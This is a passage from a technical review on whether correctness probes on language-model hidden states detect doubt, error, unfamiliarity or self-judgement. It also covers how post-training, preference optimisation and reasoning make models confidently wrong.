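When a correctness probe gives a low reading to an answer that the model repeats in every sample, there are at least four possible explanations. The probe may have detected doubt, meaning a hidden state like those the model computes when its answers vary. It may have detected the error itself. It may have detected unfamiliarity, because the model has seen little text about the subject of the question. Or it may have detected self-judgement, meaning the verdict the model would give if asked whether its answer was correct.

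On ordinary test questions these four go together. Models tend to give varying answers about obscure subjects, get them wrong, and reject those answers when asked. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show which of the four a probe relies on. To separate two explanations, one needs answers on which they make different predictions:

| Explanations | Answers to compare | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
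| Doubt or error | Right and wrong answers with the same answer probability | A probe that detects only doubt scores them alike. |
| Doubt or unfamiliarity | Answers with high and low semantic entropy, about equally well-known subjects | A probe that detects only unfamiliarity scores them alike. |
| Error or unfamiliarity | Right and wrong answers about equally well-known subjects | A probe that detects only unfamiliarity scores them alike. |
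| Error or self-judgement | Right answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses | The two explanations predict opposite rankings. |
| Doubt or self-judgement | Endorsed and rejected answers with the same answer probability | A probe that detects only doubt scores them alike. |
| Unfamiliarity or self-judgement | Endorsed and rejected answers to the same question | A probe that detects only unfamiliarity scores them alike. |

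Tan and colleagues came close to making the first comparison. Their probes separated self-consistent errors from correct answers that were also mostly unanimous, so the probes must have detected something besides the spread of the samples. They could have been detecting error, unfamiliarity or self-judgement.

### Errors that look like recall

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Obama is a familiar subject, but his name often appears with Chicago in text, and the model follows that association. Answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is probably the same kind of mistake. When a person's name is rare in the training data, a model may also answer wrongly, say with "Portland", but only because Portland is a plausible city.

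Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors into these two kinds by testing how much each answer depended on the subject's name. They asked LLaMA-3 8B and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then ran the model again while blocking attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, from the tokens of the person's name. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured how far this moved the output distribution:

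$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions before and after blocking. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. If "Chicago" and "Honolulu" are the only possible answers and blocking the name lowers "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, the divergence is 0.28. If "Chicago" falls only to 70%, it is 0.007.

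An error counts as association-driven if its divergence is above the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) met this condition. The others are "unassociated" errors, which depend less on who the question is about.

Association-driven errors look like recall because the model seems to produce them by the same steps. When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information about the person at the name's tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and the upper layers extract an answer from it. Cheang and colleagues found that the first two steps were about as strong for association-driven errors as for correct answers, and weaker for unassociated errors.

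By layer 25, the last-token hidden states for different right answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means two vectors point the same way), since each carried information about a different person. The average was also about 0.2 for association-driven errors. The hidden states for unassociated errors had received less information about the person and stayed more alike, at about 0.5. Part of this evidence is circular, because the researchers had used attention from the name to define the groups. But they got the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the last token, which they had not used to define the groups.

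These are the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers, for LLaMA-3:

| Score | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

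Page views, which use nothing from inside the model, separate unassociated errors from right answers nearly as well as the best probe does, so most of what the probe detects in those cases could be unfamiliarity. On association-driven errors, page views and answer probability are no better than guessing, but the last-token probe still reaches 0.69. The hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about error beyond familiarity, though too little to show whether a particular answer is wrong.

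Tan and colleagues' probes did better than that on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86, perhaps because many of those errors are not association-driven. Their trivia and science questions also cover many topics, which gives a probe more varied examples to learn from than four kinds of question about people.

The overlap with recall also limits attempts to train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors and 28% of those that had led to association-driven errors. But it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish association-driven errors from right answers. Training directly on association-driven errors brought the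 refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

### Baselines that don't need a probe

Before treating a probe's flag on a unanimous answer as a sign of doubt, one should therefore check how well known the answer's subject is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how to do this for a whole test set. It adds questions about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, so that not every wrong answer is about a recent event. It also fits a baseline logistic regression to features of the prompt alone, such as year, domain, length and keywords. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline's.

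Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out difficulty and familiarity as explanations for the probe's result. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the reasoning still separated right from wrong answers in this comparison. When the model's answers are unanimous, it hasn't produced a second answer to compare. A researcher can insert "Canberra" after the question and run the probe there, but the model is then processing text it was unlikely to write, and the probe may respond to that unlikelihood instead of to whether the answer is true.

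A second model can also serve as a control. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe on a model's own hidden states with probes on other models' hidden states, all trained to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If the other models' hidden states work just as well, the first probe has probably detected something about the question that any model would encode. Because models tend to get the same questions right, a fair comparison uses only questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. In that comparison, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage on factual questions but not on mathematics. This is some of the better evidence that correctness probes can detect something specific to the model, although it is correlational.

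The logits are the most important baseline for a probe when the model's answers are consistent. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model's hidden states appear to contradict its consistent output.

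However, the difference between the model's YES and NO logits had an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe. The difference was smaller for invalid conclusions but still favoured YES, so greedy decoding always produced YES. Moving the cut-off away from zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The consistency came mostly from a bias towards YES, and most of the information the probe found was already in the output logits. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

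Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose this disagreement. If the logits rank the answers well, the model's threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the information isn't reaching the output. If neither does, there is no sign of the information, as with long sequences of moves on a grid, where the logits scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. In ordinary question answering, they also found that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data, so the answer's wording should also be used as a baseline.

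### When correctness and self-judgement conflict

A probe that beats these baselines may still be detecting self-judgement, since models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers where the two conflict. Each of four models answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only answers for which the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% stayed in the study. This produces four groups:

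| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

Lu took the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the question about belief appeared in the text, and averaged it within each group. With $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ as the averages, two directions follow:

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

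$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers with correctness held fixed, and the correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers with self-judgement held fixed. Their sum is exactly $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones. When most of the training data comes from those two groups, an ordinary correctness probe will learn something close to this sum, and its performance on similar data can't show which of the two directions its predictions depend on.

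The answers in groups B and C are either right but rejected or wrong but endorsed, so they can show whether a direction tracks correctness or self-judgement. A direction that tracks correctness should score the right answers higher, while one that tracks self-judgement should score the endorsed answers higher. Lu fitted both kinds of direction on mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, which gives eight tests across the four models. The self-judgement direction ranked the answers by endorsement with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction ranked them by correctness with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.44, always below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Since endorsement and correctness are exact opposites in these two groups, an AUROC of 0.17 for correctness is the same as 0.83 for endorsement.

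A simpler direction, the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, also scored wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87, even though it used no information about self-judgement. The gap between the self-judgement and correctness directions remained after Lu controlled for the answer's log-probability and length, so self-judgement in this sense isn't just answer probability.

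If a probe flags the answer "Sydney", an easy check is to ask the model whether "Sydney" is correct. If the model answers no, the probe may have detected only what P(True) would also have detected. In Tan and colleagues' Llama example, a probe transferred from another question set outperformed P(True) on self-consistent errors (0.73 against 0.63). That probe probably detected more than the model's judgement of its own answers, unless P(True) is just a noisy measure of that judgement.

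Lu's results are limited to four models with at most 14 billion parameters. The conflict cases come from confident judgements on selected questions, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. Every question in the main tests had both right and wrong answers among its eight samples, which excludes self-consistent errors. The directions are differences between averages, so a probe trained on the topic where it will be used could track correctness better.

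### Training that teaches a model to predict its own consistency

Training directly on correctness doesn't prevent a readout from following the samples. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, each with adapters and a linear probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the right option. They computed output consistency from the probabilities of all $M$ options instead of from samples:

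$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

The test questions covered topics absent from training. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73.

On medical questions, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.81 with its actual accuracy but at 0.94 with its output consistency. Accuracy and consistency differ most when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 1% and its consistency is 0.88. The consistency would be the same if the 97% were on the right option. The trained model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many such questions, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

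The pattern reversed with arithmetic questions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, probably because the test topics were much closer to the training topics. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency again when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. Predictions for individual questions also shifted from following accuracy towards following consistency as the questions got further from the training data.

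A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency but mostly failed to track accuracy. This suggests that the original probe, which read the end of the network, was not simply copying the output probabilities.

On unfamiliar topics, such a readout will therefore tend to agree with repeated sampling in the cases where disagreement would be useful. For example, it will also be confident about "Sydney". The result applies less directly to probes that read the hidden state after the answer, because these models made their predictions before answering and the adapters also changed the models.

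### Separate features for uncertainty and error

If doubt and error correspond to different parts of the hidden state, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each layer's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the active features are drawn from 32,768 possible ones.

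They gave the model about 7,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the entropy of its probabilities for the four options. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. Some features met both conditions. The researchers then set features to zero while the model answered:

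| Type of feature | Number in Llama | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Accuracy fell, by up to 10.2 percentage points for a single feature. |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Accuracy hardly changed, by −0.03 points on average. |
| Both | 102 | On new questions, suppressing 55 of them cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. |

The last row is the best reason to treat uncertainty and correctness separately. Suppressing those features removed three-quarters of the uncertainty in the token probabilities but left nearly all the errors. The researchers had selected the 55 features because they reduced entropy without harming accuracy, so this result was partly expected. But random features that passed the same selection had almost no effect. The pattern also appeared in a Gemma model, though more weakly.

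The result for incorrectness features is harder to interpret because many of the features that Patel and colleagues call functionally inert may have little to do with errors. Classifiers that used only these features predicted correctness at close to chance. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label. They also didn't correct for the number of features tested, so about 250 of every 10,000 unrelated features would pass by chance.

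Selecting features by their activity is also a problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such associations generally can't determine what changing a feature will do. In one example, where a model continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 35% to 40%. Patel and colleagues tested at most five features of each type per layer, ranked by the size of the association, so they could easily have missed the features that affect the output.

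The study therefore supports using separate measures for uncertainty and correctness. It gives much less support to the idea that the model contains an error signal its output doesn't reflect. The best three features at one layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 from output entropy.

### Evidence that models act on their confidence

None of this shows whether a model uses its confidence for anything. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied this through abstention, using 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

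1. The models answered with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to improve its calibration, and separately asked the models how confident they were.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining.
3. The researchers changed the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it decided whether to abstain.
4. They told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

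With the fifth option available, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% on all questions in the first phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the standardised effect was about ten times that of question difficulty or any other alternative predictor. Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. In the fourth phase, confidence affected abstention about as much as the instructed threshold did.

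For the third phase, the researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average hidden states of the second group from those of the first, then added or subtracted the resulting vector on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these with no intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

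This is a very large effect, but the vector may contain more than confidence in the answer. The researchers built it from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may also include a tendency to pick option 5 regardless of confidence. Their statistical breakdown attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers and 26% to a change in the rule that relates confidence to abstention. This doesn't resolve the problem, because under greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when option 5 has the highest probability, so a shift away from that option is nearly the same as abstaining less. The first two phases avoid the problem because they measure confidence before option 5 is introduced, but they show only a correlation. Together, the phases make a good case that models act on something like confidence.

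This doesn't contradict the other studies, which mostly concern how well internal signals track the truth. Kumaran and colleagues agree with them on that point. Just before Gemma answered, its hidden states explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. They predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token-based confidence. Any further information they held about correctness had no clear relation to abstention.

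These studies suggest that a model computes a confidence signal and acts on it, but that a firmly learned error can raise this signal as much as a fact does. A probe that contradicts a unanimous answer is unlikely to have found the main signal behind the model's behaviour, since that signal mostly agrees with the samples. The probe has more likely learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. It can still help catch errors, but it is weak evidence that the model is unsure.

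One exception is that a model could give an answer a high probability and still have a second, less favourable assessment that affects what it does. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token-based confidence (about 0.3 to 0.4), yet it independently predicted abstention in all four models. Some disagreements between a probe and the samples could therefore reflect this second assessment.

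The most direct way to check what a probe has detected is to intervene on the model, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to where to intervene. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in a Gemma model and listed the 100 sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with it. Only 12 were among the 100 features to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped the output on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When they repeated the test with five random seeds, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%).

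### A checklist for claims about internal uncertainty

Someone who wants to claim that a model "internally represents" uncertainty about its repeated answers should be able to do the following:

1. State what the probe's training labels were and which token it reads, and report its AUROC on unanimous answers separately.
2. Show that it beats predictions from the question text, the subject's popularity, the wording of the answer and the model's own logits.
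3. Compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar subjects, and test whether another model's hidden states work just as well.
4. Ask the model to judge its answers, and check how the probe ranks right answers that it rejects against wrong answers that it endorses.
5. Repeat the test on topics absent from training, and see whether the readings follow accuracy or output consistency.
6. Change the part of the hidden state that the probe uses, and see whether the model abstains more or less often than after random changes of the same size.

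A probe that beats the baselines is enough evidence to claim that the hidden states help predict errors. Claiming that the information concerns doubt specifically requires the comparisons involving familiarity, self-judgement and new topics. Claiming that the model uses this information also requires the intervention, ideally on questions where the model's answers are unanimous and it has the option to abstain.

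## Finding out why a model repeats a wrong answer

A probe that flags a repeated wrong answer doesn't explain why the model repeats it. Ten copies of "Sydney" could come from a wrong association in the training data, but they could also come from a low sampling temperature. There are at least five candidate causes:

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings hide the alternatives. | Other cities appear at temperature 1 without truncation. |
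| The answer format favours one option. | The model switches to another city when the options move. |
| The model learned a false belief from its data. | "Sydney" survives rewording, and the base model also gives it a high probability. |
| Post-training sharpened a weak guess. | The base model spreads its probability over several cities. |
| Reasoning converges on one error. | The wrong answers vary more with reasoning switched off. |

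Several causes can combine to make a model repeat an answer. A base model might give "Sydney" a 60% probability, post-training might raise that to 90%, and sampling at temperature 0.5 would then raise it to 99%.

### Guesses that post-training makes confident

The most detailed evidence on sharpening comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, which compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The researchers took one greedy answer to each question and counted it as a confident error if it was wrong and had a length-normalised probability of at least 95%.

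| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because the tuned models also give many more confident right answers. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers in which it has 95% confidence or more. Only the five base models meet that standard. Grading mistakes explain little of this, since two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493.

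Even if every confident error in a base model survived tuning, these counts mean that false beliefs the base model already held with the same confidence would account for only 3% to 10% of the tuned model's confident errors. The study doesn't follow individual answers, so the base model may have assigned 90% probability to some of the remaining wrong answers and 20% to others.

The researchers then drew ten samples for each confident error at temperature 0.7. They describe 68.4% of the errors as rigid, meaning that the samples reproduce the same false answer. But 68.4% is probably the share of individual samples that repeated the error, which would overstate how many errors were repeated in all ten samples. The figure matches the detailed result for Mistral, where the most common answer made up only 74.2% of the samples on average. If 68.4% of the errors had ten identical samples, the most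 common answer to each remaining question would have appeared in fewer than two of ten samples on average, which is unlikely.

Agreement is a poor error detector under these conditions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones, though if the second figure covers only confident answers, part of the drop comes from that selection. In a test on 500 confident right answers and 500 confident errors per model, agreement between ten samples scored 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. Final-layer entropy, the entropy of the model's output distribution, scored 0.69 and 0.73.

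The logits do better here mainly because ten samples are a coarse measurement. Suppose one answer has a probability of 96% and another 99.5%, each with only one alternative. At temperature 0.7, all ten samples agree about 90% of the time for the first answer and over 99% of the time for the second, so sampling seldom reveals the difference. The answer's probability scored 0.66 and 0.72, nearly as well as the entropy, so the results don't require a separate signal of doubt. The practical gain was small. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen.

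### Is it the training or the chat format?

A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. To separate this format from the training itself, the researchers also gave the tuned models a plain question-and-answer prompt. These are the numbers of confident errors:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
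|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 (13.7×) | 1,630 (25.9×) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 (6.0×) | 637 (35.4×) |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 (4.1×) | 924 (10.0×) |

Even without the template, the tuned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper's counts don't support its conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. With the plain prompt, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The base models' prompt also included two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. The multiples aren't very stable, since Qwen3 8B's increase is 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in this one.

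*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* makes the same three-way comparison with six models on multiple-choice questions, where the weights matter much more. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models with a plain prompt, and 0.22 for the tuned models with the chat template. Training alone seems able to produce overconfidence, and the format's contribution seems to depend on the model and the task.

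Confident errors increased after every stage of training in the Tülu 3 family of Llama models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. The base model made 63. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, raised the number to 258. Preference training raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers raised it to 852. Confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less steeply, from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so length does not explain the increase.

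*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a more favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. It compared training methods on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model using identical data. The supervised version was well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and preference training made calibration worse. Benchmarks may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward guessing.

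### How preference training widens a gap without new evidence

In preference training, the model sees two replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the one that a person or another model preferred. One widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\Delta$ is how much training has changed the log odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ is set in advance, often to 0.1.

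Suppose the two replies to a question about when a small university opened are "1949" and "1851", and the model starts with 50% on each. With only two possible answers, $\Delta$ equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred one. The loss pushes this gap wider with a force of $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Supervised training on the preferred answer would push with a force of $1-p$. Relative to their starting values, the two forces shrink at very different rates:

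| Probability of preferred answer | Gap | Push from preference training | Push from supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 89% | 20% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 77% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 67% | 0.2% |

Supervised training has almost stopped by the time the answer's probability reaches 99%, whereas preference training is still at three-quarters of its initial strength. The loss doesn't depend on which year is right, so if an annotator chose "1851" because that reply sounded more assured, the model would still become more certain of it.

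That covers only the questions in the training pairs. The effect can reach other questions if training increases the scale of the logits in general. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the logit of one is higher by 1. That answer gets a probability of 73%. If training triples all logit differences, the same answer gets 95%, even though training provided no new evidence about the question.

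Mathematically, the pressure never quite disappears, but ordinary training may not go on long enough for it to matter. In one experiment, researchers applied more DPO to a Mistral model that was already instruction-tuned. Its confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,630 after one pass through the preference data. The count reached 2,409 only after eight passes, which amounts to a stress test, and accuracy had by then fallen from 48% to 44%.

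The researchers also tested a modified loss that stops rewarding a wider gap once $\beta\Delta$ reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the starting model is less certain. After eight passes, the model trained with this loss made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with standard DPO, but after one pass the reduction was only 2%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the ceiling mostly prevented new ones and removed few existing ones.

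### What the logit lens shows

To find where in the network this confidence arises, the researchers used the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits it to a 2020 post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer:

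$$P^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\bigr)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, Norm is the rescaling step the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces one logit per token. The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$.

For confident errors in the 32-layer Mistral model, the gap between the top two logits stayed at or below 0.3 up to layer 26, then passed 4 within three layers. If only these two tokens had any probability, the top token's probability would rise from at most 57% to at least 98%.

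Confident errors and confident right answers follow nearly the same path through the layers. In Mistral, the final answer's first token became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and from layer 27.3 for confident right answers. In a 36-layer Qwen model, both averages were about 35.3. If an undecided middle layer were a sign of doubt that the last layers suppress, the model would therefore also be doubting its confident right answers.

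A simpler explanation is that the middle layers don't hold information in the form the output matrix expects, a limitation *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. This mismatch can make the logit lens fail badly. The tuned-lens paper found two models for which the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer, which it applies before the output matrix. Early predictions may also be little more than defaults, since *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers mostly favour frequent tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context.

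Individual cases can still look like suppressed knowledge. When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3 8B answered "Saskatoon" with 98.7% confidence. According to the logit lens, the right answer, "Regina", ranked second at layer 16 and 14th just before the final layer. But the lens might rank any well-known city in the province highly at layer 16. To argue that the model recalled the right answer and then discarded it, one would need to show that Regina stood out from equally familiar cities. The example is also one of only eight that the researchers selected as illustrations.

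Probes found more than the lens did, separating confident right answers from confident errors with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.82 at four layers of three Mistral models. At layer 24, the AUROC was 0.78 for the comparison model and 0.79 after ten passes of standard DPO. Errors were therefore about as predictable from the hidden states even though the output had become more confident, which fits the idea of a sharpened guess. But more than half the questions come from a set with many obscure subjects, so the probes may mostly have detected that a subject was unfamiliar.

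### When reasoning converges on one error

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studies the effect of reasoning using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a reasoning chain using the same weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one can't isolate that effect, because the two usually differ in training data and much else. Each Qwen3 model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.6.

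The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Four of the six wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 18. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered ways to draw two wrong answers, and in 4 × 3 = 12 of them both answers are 12, so the index is 12/30 = 0.40. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers matched and 0 if they all differed.

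Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, off → on | 32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

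A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and those that remain may come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that produced at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Four of the ten original differences have confidence intervals that include zero, and all ten come from two closely related models, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference.

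Majority voting works by outnumbering scattered errors, yet on MATH-500 it removed about the same share of the 8B model's errors with reasoning as without it. Without reasoning, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4%, which eliminated 32% of the errors. With reasoning, accuracy rose only from 94.8% to 96.4%, but there were far fewer errors to remove, and voting eliminated 31% of them.

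Concentrated errors do little harm overall because they can outvote the right answer only when most samples are wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning cut the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Among those problems with at least one right sample, the rate at which voting found the right answer fell from 13% without reasoning to 7% with it for the 8B model, and from 20% to 15% for the 32B model. Reasoning thus seems to leave fewer problems with mostly wrong samples but make voting less likely to solve the ones that remain, though Althoubi regards the voting rates as only suggestive because so few problems qualified.

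Agreement was also slightly worse at identifying errors with reasoning. For the 8B model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. When a reasoning model makes a mistake, its samples look more like those for a right answer than a non-reasoning model's do.

Reasoning can also change how answer probability relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six confidence signals to predict correctness, including agreement, answer length and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For the 8B model, log-probability had a weight of +0.13 without reasoning and −0.18 with it. When the model had reasoned, a more probable answer was thus more likely to be wrong than a less probable one that matched it on the other five signals. This may be because the probability after reasoning mostly measures how firmly the chain has already settled on an answer. The reversal didn't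 occur in the 32B model, where the weight was negative in both modes. The weights also come from single fits without confidence intervals. On its own, log-probability might still tend to be higher for correct answers, but a monitor that gives it the same weight in both modes could treat a sign of error as a sign of correctness.

### Learned associations and missing definitions

Some errors, such as the association-driven errors that Cheang and colleagues identified, are already likely before post-training or reasoning has any effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. Clapton did play with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the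 record label is more strongly associated with Clapton in the training data.

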